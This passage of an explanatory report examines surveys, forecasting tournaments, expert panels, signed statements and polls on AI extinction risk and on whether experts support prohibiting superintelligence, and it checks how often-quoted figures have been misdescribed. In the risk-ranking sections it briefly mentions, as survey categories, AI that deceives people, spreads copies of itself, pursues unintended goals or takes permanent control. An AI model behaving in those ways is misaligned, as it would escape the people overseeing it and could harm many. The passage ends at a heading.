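No published survey appears to ask a broad sample of AI researchers or AI company staff whether superintelligence should be prohibited. Field's question comes close, but he had too few respondents to estimate what the profession thinks. The AAAI panel asked about halting research on AGI rather than superintelligence. The majority in the 2026 survey that Sandle described combines people who want a slightly slower pace with people who want a complete stop.

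Members of the rationalist community, which has discussed AI risk on internet forums for many years, have answered more direct questions. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* reports that rationalists seem to prefer a global pause either now or soon. Anyone on the forum could take part, so the result doesn't reliably represent that community, let alone AI researchers.

Public statements by company staff are no substitute for a survey. In July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked for government help to build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Someone can support having the ability to slow down while hoping it will never be needed.

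The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, estimates that roughly 4% of staff signed, and a much higher share of the best-known people. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, avoided signing anything in public, or wanted a stronger statement, and only a survey could tell these groups apart.

A useful survey of researchers would include the same choices on superhuman AI that Bryson Gillette gave the American public. It would also cover what evidence of safety researchers would accept, which could matter more than whether they support a ban in principle. Company staff would need a convincing guarantee of anonymity, because their employers might object to their answers and many hold visas tied to their jobs. Without such a survey, nobody can say how far researchers are from the "broad scientific consensus" that the *Statement on Superintelligence*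 sets as a condition for lifting a prohibition.

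## Forecasting panels and structured expert judgment

The AI Impacts questionnaire took about fifteen minutes, and nobody asked respondents to defend their numbers. Forecasting panels have far fewer participants, who do much more work. The organisers choose the participants, ask for written reasons, and then show them other participants' arguments or ask them the same question again months later. Some panels also include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of them qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

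*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that surveying the same people repeatedly helps to separate real changes of mind from noise. Two ordinary surveys may disagree simply because different people replied. But a hand-picked panel can't show how common a view is among AI researchers, and some of the best-known figures come from only about thirty people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

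From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They first made their own forecasts, then argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The Institute paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and scored higher the closer they came.

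The AI figures in the table come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the all-cause figures come from the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
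| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts in the first two rows are the 29 or 30 AI specialists, and those in the last two come from all the fields. The AI experts' 3% is close to the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys, which also counted permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of the AI experts'. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

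The sceptics' best arguments were that killing everybody would be hard because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and people would fight back. Worried participants replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, or improve itself until it found some other method, and that it would need to succeed only once. The sceptics' arguments apply mainly to extinction. An AI could kill billions of people and still leave far more than 5,000 alive, which helps explain why both groups thought a catastrophe was several times as likely as extinction.

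Both groups, even the superforecasters, gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks.

### Why the debate changed so few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither side had materially moved the other. They suggest that people sought evidence for what they already believed, especially on distant questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI did make unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

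The discussion may also have failed for more ordinary reasons. In comments on the Institute's announcement, participants recalled waiting a week or more for replies, reading hastily written notes, and belonging to teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that better-organised discussion would also fail.

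In a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected the best of these to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. Their views were closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, so part of the dispute was about how soon such harm might happen.

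Neither group's credentials settle which one is right. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts probably included unusually many people who already worried about extinction. The superforecasters had shown their accuracy mostly on political and economic questions looking up to two years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 of the questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall.

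The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of AI progress that followed. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. This is a good reason not to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% just because superforecasters have a better overall record. It doesn't show that 3% is right, since someone who predicts the speed of AI progress well may still misjudge its consequences.

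Hadshar reports that superforecasters raised their extinction estimate from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace all human labour would arrive by 2070. But the first estimate was for extinction caused by AI, while the second was for human extinction with no cause specified. Superforecasters had already given a median of 1% for extinction from any cause, so the change of wording could account for the whole increase. The increase therefore doesn't establish that their optimism rested largely on expecting slow progress.

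Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among the AI experts, the top fifth at this task, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Superforecasters outscored experts at it only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Institute began asking a panel of 339 experts for forecasts every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff. The Institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, so the panel's results don't seem to depend much on which profession is best represented.

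The ninth survey, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate answers for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress until 2030.

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
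|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one.

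None of these figures is an estimate of extinction. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would be the worst in recorded history, with more than 800 million dead, but most people would survive. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of this size. If that ratio still held, the 10% chance of catastrophe would correspond to a 2.5% chance of extinction, but this is a rough guess because the ratio comes from a different group of people.

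The figures also leave out some outcomes that the AI Impacts surveys counted. If AI took permanent control of the world without killing many people, that would not meet the 10% threshold, and neither would a spread of dictatorship. The panel's median expert estimated a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

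Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. People who predict such a restriction may or may not support it. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Both were already public, so the order did not count as restricting a first release.

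### A smaller disaster and the public's lower estimate

Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often imagined AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Such an event would not require superintelligence, and the high estimates provide almost no evidence about human survival.

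The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts on this question, unlike in 2022. They may therefore be sceptical about extinction in particular rather than about AI's dangers in general. Forecasters can also look at past cases when estimating the chance of a single accident with 50 deaths.

Opinion polls make Americans look more alarmed than the panel's public does. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Yet more than half of the panel's public gave a 50-death event by 2050 less than an even chance. Anything that destroyed humanity by then would kill far more than 50 people, so the two results are consistent only if people expect the end after 2050, if the samples differ greatly, or if many poll respondents say "likely" without having a probability above 50% in mind. The last explanation is probably the most important, but the samples do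 differ. The panel's public includes people who have taken part in other forecasting studies and may be more careful with numbers.

The 35% also counts against the idea that ordinary people worry because they overestimate AI. In spring 2026 the panel rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the public's mean was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. People who expect AI to change society less will naturally expect it to do less harm, so the public's estimate of the danger could rise if they come to share the experts' view of AI's power.

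### Which scenario late 2026 resembles

The risk estimates differ fivefold or more between slow and rapid progress. The panel defines slow and rapid progress by what AI can do by the end of 2030, at no more than the cost of a human professional and about as reliably, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an expert eight hours | Almost all that take five days or less | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
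| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Rapid advances that improve on existing technology | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

In research, AI had surpassed the slow scenario by late 2026, four years early. In summer 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and a quarter of experts gave less than 30%. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. In mathematics, at least, AI already resembles the rapid scenario, in which it can compete with and surpass the best human minds.

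AI research is also speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They have long been among the forecasters who expect the fastest progress, but if they are even roughly right, AI will meet the rapid scenario's description of research well before 2030.

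Robots and cars are harder to match to a scenario, and progress in mathematics is a poor guide to them. The moderate scenario requires driverless taxis that can go anywhere a human driver can, so a panelist who gave physical tasks as much weight as mental ones might choose a slower scenario. Overall, progress as of late 2026 looks closest to the moderate scenario and is moving towards the rapid one, so the estimates of 1%, 5% and 10% deserve more attention than the lower row of estimates.

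The panel's forecasts have changed little. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their mean forecast of AI's impact by 0.20 points and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39, while 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. In spring 2026 the median expert still expected AGI by 2050, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave, which covered benefits under rapid progress, such as longer lives and greater wealth. The catastrophe figures therefore date from before the autumn's advances.

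### The 23% that was not a probability

Deriving a single risk figure from the panel requires knowing how likely experts think each scenario is. The panel's first report, in November 2025, seemed to supply these probabilities. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

The questionnaire had asked something else: what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two can differ. If an expert gives rapid progress a probability $p$, and expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share $b$ if it doesn't, the best answer to the question is

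$$pa+(1-p)b$$

An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 15% to see it even if it doesn't, would answer 22.5%. An expert who thinks it has a 30% chance, and expects 70% to recognise it if it happens and about 2% to see it if it doesn't, would give the same answer. An average answer of 23% is therefore compatible with quite different beliefs about AI. Some participants also misread the question, and at least one superforecaster said so publicly.

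Murphy and colleagues corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". They defended the question by saying that "rapid progress" has no objective test, while a vote in 2030 will let them score everyone's accuracy. They also replied that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, but this question came closest to asking whether transformative AI is near, and the 23% is easy to quote by itself. titotal suggested asking people for their own probabilities as well as their predictions of the vote, which would have kept the scoring and avoided the confusion.

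An earlier critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious, so experts who expected less progress had no option that matched their view. Later events have mostly shown that the slow scenario was not too ambitious for research and software. The objection to the design still holds, because the lowest option suggests to respondents the smallest amount of progress that is plausible.

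### The Delphi study of 2026

A Delphi study is designed to measure how far experts agree after seeing each other's reasons. They give ratings anonymously, read the others' ratings and arguments, and can then revise their own ratings. Anonymity reduces the pressure to follow famous colleagues, and the extra rounds clear up disagreements that come only from misunderstood definitions.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The participants came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They rated 24 risks on a scale from negligible to catastrophic harm over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if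 organisations and governments took no further measures.

The five worst risks by average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The category nearest to loss of control, AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, ranked sixth or lower. But dangerous capabilities, which ranked first with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, covers AI that deceives people or spreads copies of itself, whether the cause is human misuse, an accident or an AI with the wrong goals. How high loss of control ranks therefore depends on how much of that category a reader counts as loss of control.

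When the experts assumed practical safety measures, they still gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five of them more than 10%. Unintended goals was not one of the five, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%.

These numbers look far higher than the forecasting panel's 0.08% to 1% for 2030, mainly because the threshold is far lower. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. The panel's threshold of killing 10% of humanity would take about 800 times as many deaths. Saeri and colleagues also reported means, while the panel's figures are medians. The 24 percentages can't be added together, because an AI that helped somebody build a biological weapon could count under two headings.

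Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the three thresholds may not be equally bad, and that participants may have focused on financial loss because it was the easiest to estimate. One of them, Peter Slattery, told MIT Sloan that the aim was to show what experts think deserves attention now, not what will definitely happen. The ranking suits that aim better than the percentages. Competition between AI developers, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5.

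## Claims of broad agreement, checked against the surveys

Nobody has surveyed a broad sample of AI researchers on whether to prohibit superintelligence. People who say that experts want a ban therefore rely on signed statements and a few percentages from surveys about risk. They often cite a real number but misdescribe who answered or what they were asked. Claims that researchers aren't worried, or that the public wants faster progress, have similar faults.

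### Three signed statements

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It did not call for a pause on AI development in general.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CIO Dive counted more than 300 names at the launch.

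The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 makes the strongest demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton and Bengio among the first signers, along with Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry. The statement's own page has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Another Future of Life Institute page gives 134,015, presumably a later count.

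| Statement | What signers ask for | What a signer could still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies should build superintelligence once they have better safety rules |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Priority for reducing extinction risk | Companies should carry on building it now |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Someone should build it eventually, or nobody ever should |

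The texts differ considerably. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but signed the Center's sentence, as Fortune (2023) reported. His company went on building more powerful AI, which the sentence does not rule out. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but signers had agreed only that both deserve priority, so someone who considers nuclear war far more likely could also have signed.

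People who sign a letter may also want more or less than it asks for. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström told the GU Journal, a University of Gothenburg magazine, that he signed the pause letter without hesitation although a pause was "not enough". He hoped it would help persuade people to stop developing such systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that not all signers fully agreed with the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that four researchers whose work the letter cited expressed concern.

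### Who the signers are, and who is missing

According to a summary of one opinion survey, "over 33,700 experts" had signed the pause letter, but anyone could sign through a form on the website, and pranksters added some people who had not signed. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, was not much more careful. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) describes the signers as "more than 30,000 experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". In its FAQ, the Institute counted over 1,500 professors and over 1,800 chief executives, but did not say how many of them worked on AI.

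Descriptions of the 2025 statement also misstate who signed it. The headline of Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) described a mixed group of AI experts and public figures as technology leaders. The first signers also included five Nobel laureates, but Hinton appears to be the only one of the five known for AI research. The Institute now checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. These checks help to show that signers are real people, but they don't test expertise.

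Even a list of only AI researchers couldn't measure agreement, because nobody counts the people who declined. If the Center for AI Safety had approached 330 researchers and 300 had signed, that would suggest near-unanimity among those approached, but 300 signatures from 20,000 researchers could represent a small minority. CIO Dive noted that nobody from Amazon or the AI company Hugging Face had signed. Their staff may have disagreed, followed company policy or never received an invitation.

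Opponents have also collected signatures. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter with more than 1,300 names that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. Another Fortune (2023) story that week had a headline about AI experts playing down the "nightmare scenario" of evil robot overlords. Someone who judged expert opinion by the number of signatures could have concluded that the profession had stopped worrying between March and July.

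A list of names is good evidence that some leading people hold a view, which is a more modest claim than broad agreement. Hinton and Bengio's signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement, for example, show that some serious AI scientists worry about extinction.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that half of all AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. He cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey and asked readers to imagine half of all astronomers saying the same of an approaching asteroid. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made a similar claim in a popular talk.

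Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traced the claim it disputes to an AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts invited 4,271 people, and 738 replied. Of these, 162 answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, and 81 of them put the chance at 10% or more. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also checked the claim, pointed out that it came down to 81 people, and was not convinced by the survey.

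Some of these objections are weaker than they sound. The 4% response rate that the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin gets by dividing 162 by 4,271 is too low, because AI Impacts put this question to only some of the respondents. Techdirt objects that 81 people can't represent hundreds of thousands of researchers, but the precision of a random sample depends on how many people answer, and hardly at all on the size of the population.

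Other objections are stronger. The respondents had all published at one of two machine-learning conferences, and only 17% of those invited replied, so Tegmark should have written "respondents" instead of "AI researchers". He also left out disempowerment, which may account for much of the risk respondents had in mind. And he seems to have attached the result of a question about loss of control to the wording of a more general one, because he wrote of AI causing extinction without mentioning loss of control. AI Impacts had asked 149 people the general question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, and their median was 5%, half the median for loss of control. Harris did mention the inability to control AI.

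Sundin accuses Tegmark and Harris of picking the more alarming of two questions with small samples. However, a third question in the same survey partly supports them. Of the 559 people who divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. "About half" was a reasonable rough description of the respondents in 2022.

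It is less accurate for the larger 2023 survey, where the share ranged from 38% to 51% across four questions. Non-response adds uncertainty. A participant in an exchange on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* guessed that a reported 40% could really be 30% or 50%.

The claim also changed as people repeated it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times of "over 700 top academics", according to Sundin, although fewer than a quarter of that number had answered the question. The GU Journal reported Tegmark as saying that half of researchers put the risk at approximately 10%. That omits "at least", so it doesn't account for the people who gave much higher estimates. Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that her team's brief write-up of the 2022 survey may have contributed to misunderstandings.

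The asteroid comparison also makes the number seem more reliable than it is. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and calculate the chance of an impact, but AI researchers were estimating the effects of machines that did not exist. Sundin compares this to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. The lack of anything to measure is a reason to distrust the number, but not to think the true risk is lower.

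### "95% of Americans" and the experts who "want to ban it"

When the Future of Life Institute launched its 2025 statement, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" and that "experts want to ban it". The 95% figure comes from the Institute's poll of 2,000 adults and apparently counts everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

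That counts everyone else as opposed, including people who took no clear position and the roughly 11% who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Those processes include competition between companies, so although people in that last group might dislike a reckless race, the poll does not show that they oppose the current one.

The claim about experts has less support. Tegmark could cite the eminent AI scientists who signed, but they don't necessarily represent experts in general. In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 70% of respondents opposed halting research on AGI until control mechanisms were fully developed. Tegmark himself wrote in 2023 that many researchers opposed efforts to prevent superintelligence and that "superintelligence denial" was common even among AI safety experts. Opinion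 may have changed since, but no survey has shown that most researchers want a ban.

Stuart Russell, one of the signers, described the proposal in the same announcement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because the prohibition would end once its two conditions were met. But most people would still call it a ban, because companies could not legally build superintelligence until then.

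### "A strong consensus"

The Future of Life Institute says its poll reveals "a strong consensus" against developing superhuman AI, either at all or until scientists agree that it is safe. In the poll, 64% of respondents took one of these positions. The Institute can't easily use "consensus" to mean little more than a majority, as some people do, because its own statement would prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety. If 64% were enough, the prohibition could end while more than a third of scientists still thought superintelligence unsafe, and the Institute would surely object to that.

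The Institute's standard for a strong scientific consensus would also support conclusions that the Institute would reject. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. By that standard, this would count as a strong scientific consensus that such AI will probably turn out well.

Hardin's announcement also describes the 64% as people who think nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. That leaves out the 30% who said "never", nearly half of the group. The other 34% chose an answer about confirming that superhuman AI is safe, which did not specify that scientists would confirm it. Both changes make the poll sound more like the statement the Institute was launching.

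Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Institute, was more accurate. It reported the two groups separately, and its description of the public as "broadly in agreement" with the signers is fair.

The announcement also describes the statement and the poll as evidence of "a growing global consensus", and quotes the Institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that the Institute had asked "humanity" and that people found the plans unacceptable. But the poll covered only the United States, and the Chinese students surveyed in 2024 were more likely to oppose a six-month pause than to support one. A single poll also can't show that agreement is growing.

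### "A broad consensus in the field"

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that "a broad consensus in the field" regards catastrophe from misaligned AI as a significant threat that should be addressed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and propose a halt led by the United States and China. They include a citation for the sentence and also offer as evidence the Center for AI Safety's statement, Bengio's personal estimate of 20%, and the 38% of respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

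If 38% saw at least a 10% chance, 62% saw a smaller one. That doesn't refute the claim, since a 5% chance of catastrophe could also be a significant threat, but only 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. The best support for agreement that something should be done is that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, though that research covered more than misalignment.

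Scher and colleagues chose the lowest of the survey's four figures, although the question about losing control of AI was closer to their subject. On that question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number but overstated what it showed. They are more accurate in their introduction, where they write that "experts differ" in their assessment.

Lists of famous people's estimates can also give a false impression of agreement. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that some of AI's most influential figures had held this position for years. It cited estimates of 10% to 20% from Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei.

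These people were not all estimating the same thing. Hinton's figure covers three decades, and Scher and colleagues quote Amodei on something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. The picture of expert opinion also depends heavily on which three or four researchers a writer chooses. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the risk effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

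### Claims that researchers are not worried

The title of Karanam's article on the University College London survey suggests that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat of AI. This is based on the 3% who named it as their greatest worry, but researchers can be concerned about a threat without ranking it first. The same reasoning would imply that they are not concerned about bias (4.5%), privacy (4.0%) or environmental harm (1.3%). Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6%, and only 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

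The claim that only 5% of researchers see a danger is a misreading of the AI Impacts median. A median of 5% means that at least half of those who answered gave a probability of 5% or higher. It is also wrong to report the median as a shared view, as in the headlines that Scientific American summarised as researchers thinking there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The answers varied too much for any single number to represent what researchers think.

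Gizmodo made a subtler error. It reported that about half of the researchers who expected more good than bad gave "a non-zero possibility" of extinction. The survey found that 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Many of the rest could have said 1% or 2%, but Gizmodo's wording implies that they all thought extinction impossible.

Sundin's fact-check misleadingly claims that "twice as many believed in a good outcome than a bad one". The claim is based on 559 people who divided 100% probability among five outcomes in the 2022 survey. Of these, 110 gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, and 50 gave an extremely bad outcome at least that much. At least 399 people, or 71%, did neither. Sundin warns readers against drawing such conclusions from the survey but still lists this one among his main points.

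Another common claim is that experts have not reached a consensus. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) states that there is none on whether or how AI might cause extinction. The article asked only five experts, too few to establish this, but the larger surveys show the same lack of consensus. Disagreement this wide makes a confident claim that we are safe as hard to justify as a confident prediction of disaster, so it doesn't imply that the danger is small.

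### Claims that the public wants speed

Officials who favour rapid AI development have often disputed the danger. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, dismissed existential risk, and that David Sacks, then its AI adviser, accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering". These remarks weren't about what the public wants, so polls can't refute them.

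Someone claiming that the public supports rapid AI development could cite the 2023 Public First poll, in which 50% of Americans wanted development to continue at the same pace or faster, but only 11% wanted it faster. By September 2026, only 8% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. The same person could also cite the 37% who would accept the risks of AI to keep America's lead over other countries, but 43% preferred to fall behind and make AI safer.

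### What each claim could have said

| Claim | Wording that the data would support |
|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction | Of the AI researchers who replied to a 2023 survey, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, depending on the question |
| 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence | In a 2025 poll, 5% of Americans wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and 64% opposed developing it for now or ever |
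| Experts want to ban superintelligence | Many prominent AI scientists want a prohibition that could later end, but nobody has surveyed the profession |
| There is a strong consensus against superhuman AI | Nearly two-thirds of Americans in one poll oppose developing it under present conditions |
| There is a broad consensus in the field on the threat from misaligned AI | Most AI researchers surveyed want more priority for safety research, but they disagree widely about the size of the risk |
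| Researchers are not concerned about extinction | Few researchers name extinction as their greatest worry |
| Only 5% of researchers see a danger | The middle estimate among researchers surveyed is a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| The public wants speed | Few Americans want AI to develop faster, but some would accept risks to stay ahead of other countries |

### Why a majority may be enough

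People who claim broad agreement can reasonably point out that polls by different organisations keep finding majorities for caution. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, introduced an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam by calling AI a rare topic that "mostly unites Americans" regardless of politics, race, age or gender. Pew's June 2026 figures support him on the general mood, since the two parties were not far apart. But by September, liberals had become much more worried than conservatives that AI could end humanity.

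The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports even larger majorities. In February 2026 the Institute showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. But the result depends on how attractive the opposing statement is, and the Institute described one choice as between a "pro-human" future and a race to replace humans, which few people would pick.

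Democracies can also act without near-unanimity. Legislators pass laws on taxes, guns and medicines when the public is far more divided than it is on AI safety standards, and a campaigner who says "most Americans support this" can make a good argument without using the word "consensus". This defence works well for oversight but is weaker for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which had 30% support in the only poll that let people choose between "never" and "not until it is safe".

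Experts don't have to agree before governments act. Scher and colleagues point out that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere insist on strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and could kill far fewer people. If a third of engineers thought a bridge had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing, the city would probably close it and investigate. This argument holds even if the worried experts are a minority, as long as they have good reasons, so campaigners have little reason to exaggerate how many there are.

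### How researchers measured agreement on climate change

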